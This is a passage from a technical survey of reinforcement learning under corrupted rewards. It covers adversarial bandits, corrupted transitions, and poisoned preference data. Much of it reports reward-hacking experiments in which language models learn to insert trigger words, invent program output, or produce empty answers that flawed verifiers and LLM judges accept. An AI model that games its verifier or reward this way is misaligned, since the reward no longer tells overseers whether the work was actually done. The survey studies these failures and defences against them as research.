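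Better estimates of the average error rates cannot solve this. As long as the overall J is positive, the formula always gives accepted answers more reward than rejected ones. Reversing the order on the affected questions would require knowing which questions have a wrong key. Cai and colleagues exclude this case from their proofs by assuming that errors depend only on whether an answer is right.

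A wrong answer key does much less harm if the model never produces the same wrong answer. If the key lists 512, for example, every answer gets a reward of 0 and GRPO learns nothing from the group. This may explain why some experiments with random wrong labels found little damage.

Zhu and Kang tested the harmful kind by using the model's own wrong answers as labels. They first rechecked those answers, and Gupta and Joshi report that 16.4% turned out to be right. Real annotation errors in BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, did about as much harm as the truly wrong labels, lowering performance by 6–12%. Algorithms designed to improve on GRPO did no better than basic GRPO. According to Gupta and Joshi, the forward correction failed even when Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rates, and only rechecking the labels helped. Rechecking can be a lot of work, since 62% of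 a sample of the database questions contained annotation errors.

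## Learning against an adversary with a limited budget

An adversary who chooses which rewards to falsify can do a lot of harm by falsifying very few. Theorists therefore assume a limit on the total falsification and study how much true reward the agent must lose as a result. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced this approach for bandits. One of its examples is click fraud, in which bots repeatedly load a competitor's advertisement without clicking on it. The program that selects advertisements then wrongly learns that nobody wants to see it.

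### What the adversary can change and see

Suppose a bandit has K levers and the agent plays T rounds. In round t, lever a has a true reward r_t(a) between 0 and 1, which the adversary may replace with an observed reward r̃_t(a). The corruption budget C limits the sum of the largest change in each round:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_a\,|\tilde r_t(a)-r_t(a)|\le C$$

Changing a reward from 1 to 0 uses 1 unit of the adversary's budget, whether or not the agent pulls that lever. The adversary can corrupt any lever's reward at any time until the budget runs out, whereas in Everitt and colleagues' theory corruption was a property of particular states.

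The adversary sees every lever's true reward for the current round, the agent's past choices, and the probabilities of its next choice, but not which lever the agent will pull. *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (2023), which extends the theory to a continuous range of levers, calls this a weak adversary. The restriction matters only if the agent chooses at random. The adversary can predict a deterministic agent's choice and use its budget only on the lever that will be pulled, but against a randomising agent it also uses budget on changes to levers that the agent doesn't pull.

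### How a few false rewards can mislead an agent

A good bandit algorithm soon pulls levers that look bad only rarely. UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard algorithm, adds a bonus to each lever's average reward and pulls the lever with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as the agent pulls that lever more. With true rewards, UCB pulls a bad lever a number of times proportional to log T, which keeps its regret low. But if false rewards make the best lever look bad, UCB rarely pulls it again, and the adversary needs to corrupt the rewards from only those few pulls to keep it looking bad.

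Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* that an adversary can pick a lever and make UCB choose it in all but a vanishing share of rounds, with changes to the rewards that total an amount proportional to log T. The adversary sees the agent's choice and the reward before deciding on a change, but doesn't need to know the levers' average rewards. The same is true of ε-greedy, which usually pulls the best-looking lever and sometimes a random one, if it explores less over time.

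Suppose two levers have average rewards 0.5 apart, each lever's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the agent plays a million rounds. For one setting of the attack, the theorem for UCB guarantees that, with 95% probability, the agent pulls the better lever at most 126 times and the adversary changes the rewards by a total of no more than about 100. The agent's true regret is then nearly 500,000.

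Algorithms designed for adversarial rewards can still be misled, but doing so takes more corruption. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) shows that the total corruption needed is at most a constant times T^α, where T is the number of rounds and T^α is the rate at which the algorithm's regret may grow. For α = 1/2 and a million rounds, T^α is 1,000. These algorithms guarantee low regret in *observed* rewards, so once the adversary has made its chosen lever look best, they have to pull that lever to keep regret low.

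### Parallel learners at different speeds

Lykouris and colleagues began with active arm elimination, an algorithm that pulls the levers in turn and permanently drops any whose average reward is clearly below another's. An adversary can make it drop the best lever by falsifying rewards during an early phase whose length is proportional to log T.

If the agent knows C, it can widen its margin of error to allow for false rewards. After n pulls of a lever, false rewards can have shifted its average by at most C/n, so the agent adds C/n to the margin. With C = 100, this adds 0.1 after 1,000 pulls. But the wider margin makes the agent slower to drop bad levers, even when no rewards are false.

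To avoid this, Lykouris and colleagues run about log T copies of the algorithm, called layers. Each round, they pick one layer at random to act, choosing layer ℓ with probability 2^−ℓ and giving layer 1 any leftover probability. If C is 100, layer 7 acts about once in 128 rounds, so it receives less than one unit of corruption on average. The adversary can't concentrate its budget on layer 7's rounds because it doesn't know in advance which layer will act.

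When a slow layer drops a lever, all the faster layers drop it too. Until then, a misled fast layer may keep pulling the wrong lever, and the more corruption there is, the slower the layer that has to correct it. The loss from corruption is therefore a multiple of the ordinary cost of learning. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is

$$O\left(\sum_{a\ne a^*}\frac{KC\log(KT/\delta)+\log T}{\Delta_a}\,\log(KT/\delta)\right)$$

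Here a* is the best lever, Δ_a is the gap between its average reward and lever a's, and O(·) leaves out constant factors. The algorithm doesn't need C as an input.

### Giving bad levers another chance

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019) removed the multiplication in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*. Their algorithm, BARBAR, never drops a lever. It works in epochs, each roughly four times as long as the last, and pulls each lever about λ/Δ̂² times per epoch, where Δ̂ is the lever's estimated gap from the previous epoch and λ is a constant. A lever with an estimated gap of 0.5 gets 4λ pulls, and one with a gap of 0.1 gets 100λ. The algorithm keeps each gap estimate from epoch m at or above 2^−m, which limits the number of pulls in the next epoch.

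Two features limit the harm from false rewards. BARBAR chooses the order of pulls at random, so C_m units of corruption in an epoch of N_m rounds shift each estimate by only about 2C_m/N_m. It also uses only the previous epoch's estimates, so older false rewards lose their influence. In the next epoch, a misjudged lever gets at most about 4N_m pulls. If its true gap is about as large as the shift, those pulls lose around 8C_m, whatever the size of the gap. Adding this up over all levers and epochs gives regret of

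$$O\left(KC+\sum_{i\ne i^*}\frac{\log T}{\Delta_i}\log\left(\frac{K}{\delta}\log T\right)\right)$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. The factor K is a real cost of this algorithm. If the adversary sets the best lever's reward to zero throughout an epoch of length C, BARBAR loses what it had learned and pulls every lever about C times in the next. Gupta and colleagues showed that an agent can avoid this factor if it knows C, the smallest gap or the best lever's average reward, but left open whether it can do so without such knowledge.

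### One algorithm for random and adversarial rewards

Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, didn't design their algorithm around a budget. They wanted a single algorithm that does well whether the rewards are random or an opponent chooses them. It keeps an estimate L_i of each lever's total loss (1 minus the reward, added up over rounds) and pulls lever i with probability

$$w_i=\frac{4}{\eta_t^2\,(L_i-x)^2},\qquad \eta_t=\frac{4}{\sqrt t}$$

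The number x makes the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm observes a loss only for the lever it pulls, so it gives more weight to losses from rarely pulled levers. This makes its loss estimates correct on average.

With random rewards, a bad lever falls behind by about Δt after t rounds. The probability of pulling it is then proportional to 1/(Δ²t), so its total number of pulls over T rounds grows with log T, as in UCB. But the probability never reaches zero, so a lever that looks bad because of false rewards can recover.

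For any sequence of rewards at all, the algorithm's regret in observed rewards is at most 2√(KT) + 10K log T + 16. If an adversary with budget C corrupts random rewards, a second bound also holds. Let

$$B=\sum_{i\ne i^*}\frac{\log T+3}{\Delta_i}+\frac{1}{\Delta_{\min}}$$

where Δ_min is the smallest gap. If there is a single best lever and 2C is larger than B, the regret in observed rewards is at most

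$$2\sqrt{2CB}+28K\log T+\sqrt K+32$$

The corruption budget C now appears under a square root in the regret bound. The adversary can change the comparison between two levers by at most 2C in total, so the true regret is at most 2C higher than this bound.

### The three bounds on one problem

The table compares how the bounds on expected regret grow for the two levers, with a gap of 0.5, a million rounds and all hidden constants set to 1. For Zimmert and Seldin's algorithm, the expression is log T/Δ + √(C log T/Δ), and the last column adds 2C to convert it to true regret. The worst possible regret is 500,000.

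| C | Lykouris and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues | Zimmert and Seldin, observed rewards | Zimmert and Seldin, true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 420 | 28 | 28 |
| 100 | 6,200 | 620 | 80 | 280 |
| 1,000 | 58,000 | 2,400 | 190 | 2,200 |
| 10,000 | no guarantee | 20,400 | 550 | 20,600 |

The regret bound is much lower when corruption adds to it instead of multiplying it. At C = 1,000, the bound for the parallel layers is 24 times as high as BARBAR's. Zimmert and Seldin's bound is lower still for regret measured in observed rewards, but nearly all of that advantage over BARBAR disappears at high corruption when regret in the table is measured in true rewards.

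Real performance also depends on the constants. With the values from its proof, BARBAR's first epoch would last about 40,000 rounds and add around 10,000 to the regret, even without corruption. Including the constants that Zimmert and Seldin state raises the observed-reward bound at C = 100 from 80 to about 980. Masoudian and Seldin (2021), in *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits*, tightened the analysis for large budgets, which lowers the bound with all constants at C = 10,000 from about 2,500 to about 2,200.

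### Why the loss grows in proportion to C

No algorithm can make the true regret grow more slowly than the adversary's budget C, even when given C in advance. Gupta and colleagues show this with two levers, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. In each of the first 2C rounds, the adversary swaps the two rewards with probability one half. This uses C of its budget on average and makes the levers look identical. The agent can only guess, so it loses an average of half a point per round, or C in total.

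Square-root bounds are possible only because performance is measured by observed rewards. When the adversary swaps the rewards, the bad lever shows a reward of 1, so pulling it counts as a gain that offsets losses in other rounds. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, proved that the square root is the best possible rate when the agent sees the reward of every option after each round, and nearly the best for bandits.

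The right measure depends on what the false rewards represent. A fraudulent click is worth nothing to the advertiser, so true regret is the relevant measure. If a road closure keeps customers away from a restaurant for a month, the lower reward is real while it lasts, and an agent is right to recommend somewhere else.

How well the agent can do also depends on what the adversary sees. For Jun and colleagues' adversary, only changes to the reward of the lever the agent has pulled count towards the budget. It can therefore mislead any algorithm that has logarithmic regret without corruption, including a randomised one, with total corruption proportional to log T. Under the weak adversary's budget, the same attack on a randomised agent would require far more corruption, at least 500,000 in the example, because the adversary would have to falsify the best lever's reward in every round where the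 agent *might* pull it. An agent that expects the stronger adversary has to keep testing levers that look bad for longer, which adds to its regret even when all the rewards are true.

### When a constant share of the feedback is false

These guarantees are useful when C is small compared with T. If a fixed share η of rounds is corrupt, C can be as large as ηT, and the lower bound then allows a loss per round that never shrinks as the agent gains experience. Gupta and colleagues give a matching upper bound when each round is open to corruption independently with probability η. Regret is then at most of order ηT plus the regret of learning without corruption, ignoring logarithmic factors.

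A small share η of corrupt rounds can still be harmless if the gap between the levers' average rewards is large enough. Suppose two levers have average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, and in corrupt rounds the adversary makes the better one show 0 and the other show 1. With η = 5%, the observed averages are 0.57 and 0.525, so the better lever still looks better. With η = 10%, they are 0.54 and 0.55, so the agent prefers the worse lever and gets 0.1 less true reward per round on average. More data makes it more confident in that choice. The worse lever starts to look better once η exceeds 1/11, or about 9%.

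A verifier with an error rate of 1% makes 10,000 mistakes in a million verdicts, so its C also grows with the length of training. If those errors are random and J is positive, the right answer still has the higher average reward, so the budget bounds are far too pessimistic.

### Why false transitions are harder than false rewards

In problems with many states, the adversary may also change where an action leads. Suppose an episode has ten steps, and opening a door on the first step leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 on each of the other nine. If the adversary diverts the agent to an empty room, the return drops from 9 to 0, although every reward the agent sees is correct. To cause the same drop with false rewards, the adversary would have to change nine of them. The diverted agent learns nothing about the rewarding room and undervalues every policy that uses the door.

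Many earlier methods could handle false rewards only because the transitions were not corrupted. When the transitions stay the same, an agent can compare policies by estimating how often each one visits each state and what those visits are worth. If the transitions change from one episode to the next, the visit counts no longer describe a single environment.

*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019), by Lykouris, Simchowitz, Slivkins and Sun, gave the first guarantees that cover both kinds of corruption. According to *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the regret in that work can be of order C√T + C², where C is the number of corrupt episodes. The 2021 paper replaced this with a bound in which corruption is only an additive cost. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust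 Reinforcement Learning*, then reached the optimal worst-case rate without knowing C, for problems with a finite table of states and actions:

$$\tilde O\left(\min\{1/\Delta,\sqrt T\}+C\right)$$

Here C is the total amount of corruption, Δ is the gap between the best and second-best policies, and Õ(·) leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. With a million episodes, a C of 100 and all constants set to 1, the 2019 expression gives 110,000, while √T + C gives 1,100. The approach extends the idea of parallel layers by choosing among learners tuned to different guesses of C.

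Large problems require generalising between states. In linear decision processes, the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a list of features that describes each state and action. Wei and colleagues have one algorithm with regret of order √T + C that takes too long to compute, and an efficient one with regret of order √((1 + C)T). For the same numbers, the two expressions give 1,100 and about 10,000. In linear contextual bandits, where the agent sees features before each choice but doesn't affect later situations, an efficient algorithm can achieve the additive rate. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) gives the optimal regret there as d√T + dC, leaving out logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features.

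One common defence gives less weight to observations from unfamiliar situations, where a single false record can change an estimate the most. Model-free methods apply these weights when they predict a number, the value of an action. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2024) applies them to learning the transitions themselves, which requires predicting a probability for every possible next state. It therefore bases the weights on total variation, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The resulting regret is of order √T + C, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

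### Fixed datasets with false records

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can't retry a suspicious action. Theories of this offline setting usually limit the share of false records rather than their total number. In Huber's contamination model, each record is genuine with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise an adversary can replace it with any record, including one with a reward of a million.

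*On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) applies this model to environments that react to the agent's policy, as when a recommendation system changes what its users like. Developers deploy a policy, collect data, retrain, and repeat. They hope to reach a stable policy, one that is still the best choice in the environment it creates. In each round, the adversary may falsify the reward and the next state in a fraction ε of the records.

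False rewards can be arbitrarily large, so the method uses a trimmed average for estimates that involve rewards. It finds the median, keeps the fraction 1 − ε of values closest to it, and averages those. Suppose ten records of the same action contain nine genuine rewards between 0.3 and 0.7, with an average of 0.5, and one false reward of 15. The ordinary average is 1.95, while the trimmed average is 0.5. A false reward of 0.65 would remain after trimming but could move the average only a little. A false next state can shift an estimate only by a limited amount, so the method uses ordinary averages for estimates that don't involve rewards.

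More data doesn't remove this remaining error. The error bounds on the method's estimates have one term that shrinks as the dataset grows and another that stays proportional to ε. Both terms are larger when the data contain few examples of some action, so estimates for rarely tried actions are the easiest to distort.

The distance between the retrained policy and the stable one is at most a term proportional to √ε, where ε is the share of false records, plus terms that don't depend on ε. The square root appears because the training objective is nearly flat around its best point, so moving the policy a small distance x from there changes the objective by only about x². If false records make the objective uncertain by an amount proportional to ε, the method can't distinguish the best policy from others within a distance of about √ε. Raising the share of false records from 1% to 4% therefore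 doubles this part of the bound. Pollatos and colleagues note that earlier offline results have losses proportional to either √ε or ε, depending on their assumptions, and leave open whether their own rate is the best possible.

The experiment tested the method on a grid of 64 squares, with 1,000 recorded trajectories per round and ten random seeds. When 1% of the records were false, raising the average size of the false rewards from 10 to 1,000 made ordinary retraining swing more and more widely but hardly affected the trimmed version. Raising the share of false records from 0.5% to 10% made both versions worse, as the theory predicts. The experiment measured how much the policy changed between rounds, not how much true reward it earned, so it does not show whether a policy that stopped changing was a good one.

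### False preferences and choices

The same model can describe a dataset of human preferences. Suppose 52% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and an adversary replaces 5% of the comparisons with votes for B. The observed share for A is 0.95 × 0.52, or 49.4%, so a reward model trained on this data ranks B higher. Even if the developers know that ε is 5%, they can't tell which answer most people prefer, because the adversary might have added votes for A instead. The true share for A could be anywhere from 46.7% to 52%. If the votes had been flipped at random at a known rate, the developers could calculate the true share exactly.

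An agent can also learn by repeatedly questioning an expert whose goal it doesn't know. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with $O(d)$ Regret* (2026) studies a version of this problem where some of the answers may be lies. Its bound on the losses in rounds with legitimate answers is of order dR + C, where d is the number of dimensions of the problem and R is a fixed scale. The bound doesn't grow with the number of rounds, and its dependence on C is again the best possible.

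This learner is efficient because its estimate can move only a limited total distance over its lifetime. But if an adversary pushes the estimate far enough in the wrong direction, it can't move far enough to return, and the learner will keep losing reward at a constant rate even if the adversary answers honestly from then on. Halving two of the learner's settings protects it against corruption up to the order of dR, even if it doesn't know C.

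## Reward errors that the agent learns to trigger

A flaw in a verifier can do serious damage even without an adversary. The policy may happen to produce an answer that the verifier wrongly accepts. Training then makes such answers more common, so these errors build up in a way that random errors can't.

### How a rare false positive takes over

Rad and colleagues liken GRPO to natural selection. They relate it to the replicator equation, which describes how competing types grow or shrink in a population:

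$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(f_i - \bar f)$$

Here p_i is the probability that the policy answers a question in way i, f_i is the average advantage of those answers, and f̄ is the average over all answers. A way of answering becomes more likely if f_i is greater than f̄. Since advantages are computed from observed rewards, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts becomes more likely just as a right one does. In Rad and colleagues' analysis of GRPO, when several ways of answering earn equal rewards, the most common one eventually displaces the others.

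Suppose a model gets an arithmetic question right one time in five, and the verifier also accepts any answer that contains a certain word, the trigger. Early in training, one triggered answer appears in a group with three failures and gets an advantage of +1.73. After many such updates, three answers in a typical group of four contain the trigger. Suppose the fourth is an honest attempt. If it is right, all four rewards are equal and its advantage is 0. If it is wrong, which has a probability of 80%, its advantage is −1.73. An honest attempt's average advantage is now −1.39, so training makes honest attempts rarer, including the right ones. Once every answer contains the trigger, all rewards are equal and learning stops.

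The trigger also has the advantage that the same word works on every question, while each right answer needs its own calculation. All the questions in a batch therefore push the shared parameters towards the trigger, an effect that an equation for a single question leaves out.

### A planted flaw in arithmetic

Egashira and colleagues planted flaws like this in an otherwise perfect checker for sums of three to six decimal numbers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with DAPO for 500 steps. Each step used 64 new questions, with four answers to each. They then tested the models on 500 other questions, with 16 attempts per question. The table shows the percentage of attempts that were right. Temperature sets how random the sampling is, and training used a temperature of 1.

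| Model and checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, temperature 1 | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Untrained, temperature 0.6 | 53.3 | 28.3 |
| Checker without errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
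| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The two trigger words led to very different results because the models learned ways of answering along with the words. With "Certainly", the model opened with the word and then worked through the sum, mostly correctly. With "python", it wrote what looked like a computer program and then made up the output.

With 16 attempts per question, the Qwen "Certainly" model solved 90.0% of questions at least once, nearly as many as the model trained without errors (91.0%). The "python" model solved only 4.0%, compared with 86.2% for the untrained model. The "Certainly" error mostly stopped the model from becoming more reliable, while the "python" error destroyed an ability it already had.

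Training also stalled with the checker that tolerates small errors. For a correct answer of 79.637, it accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every answer, which left the model little to learn from. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range by allowing errors on only one side of the correct answer. This lowered the initial false positive rate but led to worse results, especially for OLMo, probably because training pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

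False negatives did much less harm, even when they affected almost every right answer. When the checker rejected all answers in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo learned to get past the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both models then improved at arithmetic after a delay.

The pattern held across three random seeds and in a shorter run with OLMo3-32B. But all these experiments used one simple task, and the flaws were much tidier than those in most real verifiers.

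### When a trigger causes a stall or a collapse

To explain the difference between the two words, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

S_t is the set of sampled answers that contain trigger t, and A\* is each answer's advantage under the *true* reward. A positive value means that answers containing the trigger are right more often than the others. They measured this in OLMo before training, for three-word phrases that appeared in 5–15% of its answers. They then trained about 60 models, each with a different phrase as the trigger. These four are typical:

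| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The last two phrases have nearly the same conditional advantage, but only "Reason step by" did serious harm. It was common enough to take over, and the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" was rare enough that right answers without it displaced it. The two phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with the right answers they appeared in, and then learning stalled.

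In Gupta and Joshi's summary, the damage follows conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency, but these four phrases don't fit that rule. "Let me verify" has a negative product but did almost no damage, while both phrases with positive products led to lower final rewards.

The effect also depends on how often the trigger is rewarded. When "python" earned the false reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the trigger at all, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect checker. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that measure uses only true rewards, so it doesn't depend on how often the trigger works. A simpler explanation is that correct answers eventually earn more reward than the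 trigger. A model that is right 20% of the time earns more from a trigger that works 50% of the time, but that stops being true once its accuracy passes 50%.

The policy also has to produce the trigger. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw had no effect on it. But the checker that tolerates small errors made this model collapse at most settings, while it only made the base models stall.

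### Leaky program tests

A systematic false positive can also persist without growing. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied MBPP programming problems, whose tests accept some wrong programs. One group of models trained on the original tests, about three per problem, and another on a separate set of about 105 per problem. Both used the same 250 problems, with five runs of 400 steps each.

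The Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more training reward than the others. On new problems, scored with the larger set of tests, they were only 0.20 points behind, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 points behind. False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded answers in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, so the models hadn't learned to produce more of them. Zhang also found no increase over 800 steps.

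One likely reason is that each gap in the tests lets through certain wrong programs for a particular problem, so learning to write one of them doesn't help with the next problem, unlike learning to write "python" in the arithmetic experiment. Untrained models also wrote the kinds of wrong programs that the tests rewarded.

The small difference is less reassuring because training added only 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP problems, which left little gain to lose. Zhang's inspection also found that only about 48% of the false positives were wrong programs, since the larger set of tests sometimes rejects acceptable code. Two other models, also with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern. These results don't rule out learned exploitation in larger models or longer runs.

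### Language models as judges

A judge's blind spots often apply to many questions at once, so they resemble the planted trigger words more than gaps in program tests. In an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu (2026), which Gupta and Joshi describe, a language model judged answers to MATH problems with a yes or no. Five of ten runs collapsed. In most of these, the policy settled within about 170 steps on answers that contained no solution, and the judge approved them.

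A judge that scores better on a test set can be worse for training. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a model as a judge to recheck mathematical answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. They compared an off-the-shelf model with a version they had fine-tuned for the job. On a fixed set of rejected answers, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers that the judge accepted from 49% to 62% and made its approvals more reliable. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with each judge.

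| Reward | Average score on six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Rule checker alone | 55.0 |
| Rule checker and off-the-shelf judge | 57.3 |
| Rule checker and fine-tuned judge | 55.6 |

The policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge, and the observed reward diverged from the true reward at around step 450. The 55.6 figure comes from the best point in that run, so it understates the damage to a model trained to the end.

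Test sets miss such flaws partly because they are too small. Huang and colleagues used 2,000 answers from each dataset, which is large for a test set. If the policy writes a trigger once in 10,000 answers, a set of that size has only an 18% chance of containing it. A training run like the one by Egashira and colleagues samples 128,000 answers, so the trigger would appear about 13 times even if training never made it more common.

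The outcome of training depends on the policy as well as the judge's flaws, so even a complete list of those flaws wouldn't be enough to predict it. For example, the "Python" flaw ruined one Qwen model but had no effect on another. A judge's overall accuracy gives a rough indication of the outcome. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which judges with at most 81% accuracy left a policy worse than before training, while those with at least 92% improved it. But among fairly accurate verifiers, the more accurate one may not provide the better reward.

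### Why a panel of judges adds little

Using several judges should help if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven developers. Each model had to say whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. The majority answer from 100 people counted as correct.

Kohli measured how strongly each pair of judges' errors were correlated, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. The average was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

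$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

Here k is the number of judges and φ̄ is their average correlation. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the effective number of independent judges above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. A majority vote of all nine was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Better methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of this gap, even when they could use the correct answers. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

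The panel judged fixed sentences, so Kohli's results don't show how well the panel would work as a reward. Training could make the problem worse, because a policy rewarded for satisfying a majority would tend to find the errors that most of the judges share. The calculation is also based on ordinary mistakes, and judges might agree more or less often about answers that a policy has learned to produce.

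### Remedies and where they were tested

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, and each covered one task or a few models. The table lists the main results from their survey and from work by Huang and colleagues and by Egashira and colleagues.

| Remedy | Result | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the judge on known triggers | Average false positives fell from 655 to 42 per run; all eight collapses disappeared | One policy and one judge, two datasets |
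| Use a judge that gives only a verdict, without written reasoning | No exploitation | One mathematics experiment |
| Use a trusted checker every ten steps | Stalls became delays; collapse was only slower | One arithmetic task |
| Use a trusted checker every two steps | No collapse | The same arithmetic task |
| Check logic answers in an equivalent form | True and observed rewards stayed close | One type of logic problem |
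| Reduce the advantage of suspected cheating | Cheating fell from 99.9% to 24.9% of answers | One model, one kind of cheating |

A judge retrained on known triggers can still be fooled by others. A new search found triggers that fooled the retrained judges in 8.75% to 31% of cases. The drop in the average from 655 to 42 overstates the effect on a typical run, because a few collapsed runs raised the first average. The median fell from 168 to 40. Another method trains the judge to reject incomplete answers. It reduced errors on known triggers to 0.1%, but its developers tested it only on a fixed set of answers.

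The trusted checker worked even though it did not remove the trigger. In most cases the model still put the trigger in every answer, so the flawed checker accepted everything and gave no learning signal. All useful learning came from the steps with the trusted checker. With "python", this failed when the trusted checker was used only every tenth step, because the nine steps in between pushed the model towards fake programs. Using it every second step means running the more resource-intensive checker for half of the training, which removes much of the reason for having one that needs fewer resources.

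Structural checks target a particular shortcut. In the logic problems, models had to find a general rule but learned to list the answer for each case, which satisfied the original checker. Testing the answer on an equivalent version of the problem, where only a real rule still works, exposes the shortcut. Another structural approach limits the role of judges that score individual reasoning steps. Using such a judge as the whole reward lowered one small model's score on GSM8K from 71% to 31%. Consulting the judge only when every answer in a group had failed kept the model from exploiting it.

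Detection is less reliable. Gupta and Joshi report that a language model's score for detecting cheating in programming tasks rose from 0.45 to 0.63 (1 is perfect) when it could compare ten attempts. But it scored at most 0.4 on cheating that lay in the meaning of the code. The method in the table instead checks the policy's internal activity for signs of cheating. It raised the share of programming problems that the model truly solved from 1.2% to only 12.0%.

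A detector that misses some triggered answers might still prevent a collapse. If it catches half of them and gives those no reward, the trigger earns a reward only half the time, and at that rate Egashira and colleagues' models stopped exploiting "python". This would work only if the policy didn't learn to avoid detection.

### What a KL penalty can prevent

With a KL penalty, the policy maximises

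$$\mathbb{E}[U] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where U is the observed reward, π₀ is the reference model (usually the model before training) and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single question, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^{U/β} and rescales the results to add up to 1. With rewards of 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, every accepted answer becomes about 22,000 times as likely relative to a rejected one.

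Suppose the reference model writes a trigger once in 10,000 answers. On a question it gets right 20% of the time, right answers start out 2,000 times as common as triggered ones. Both grow by the same factor, so the trigger ends up in only 0.05% of answers. On a question it gets right once in a million tries, the trigger ends up in about 68% of answers. The penalty keeps the trigger rare on questions the model can already sometimes answer, but does little on the hard ones, where training should help most. A larger β would slow the growth of triggered answers, but also that of right answers.

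A different problem arises when rewards have no upper limit, as with many reward models trained on human preferences. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the observed reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. They distinguish error distributions by how rare very large errors are. In a light-tailed distribution, the probability of an error above t eventually falls at least as fast as some exponential, such as e^{−t}. In a heavy-tailed distribution, it falls more slowly than any exponential, for example as 1/t³.

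When reward errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can provably gain an arbitrarily large observed reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. It does this by answering normally nearly all the time and occasionally giving an answer whose reward error is enormous. Suppose that, with probability 10/t, a policy gives an answer whose reward error exceeds t. This raises its average observed reward by at least 10. The table shows the KL divergence this requires.

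| Error size t | Share of answers | KL, errors with probability 1/t³ | KL, errors with probability e^{−t} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

With heavy tails, larger errors let the policy make the same gain in reward with a smaller penalty. The true reward hardly changes, because the policy almost always answers as it did before training. With light tails, the penalty stays near 10 however large the errors are, and the smallest possible penalty for the same gain is about 7.6. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit.

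Independence is a strong assumption. In earlier experiments, optimising a reward model too far lowered the true reward, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that answers with large errors also tend to be bad. Their theorem shows that a harmful policy with a low KL divergence exists, but not that training will find it. The two open reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed. When they searched one of them for extreme scores, they found answers so unlikely that using them 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by about 13 units and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

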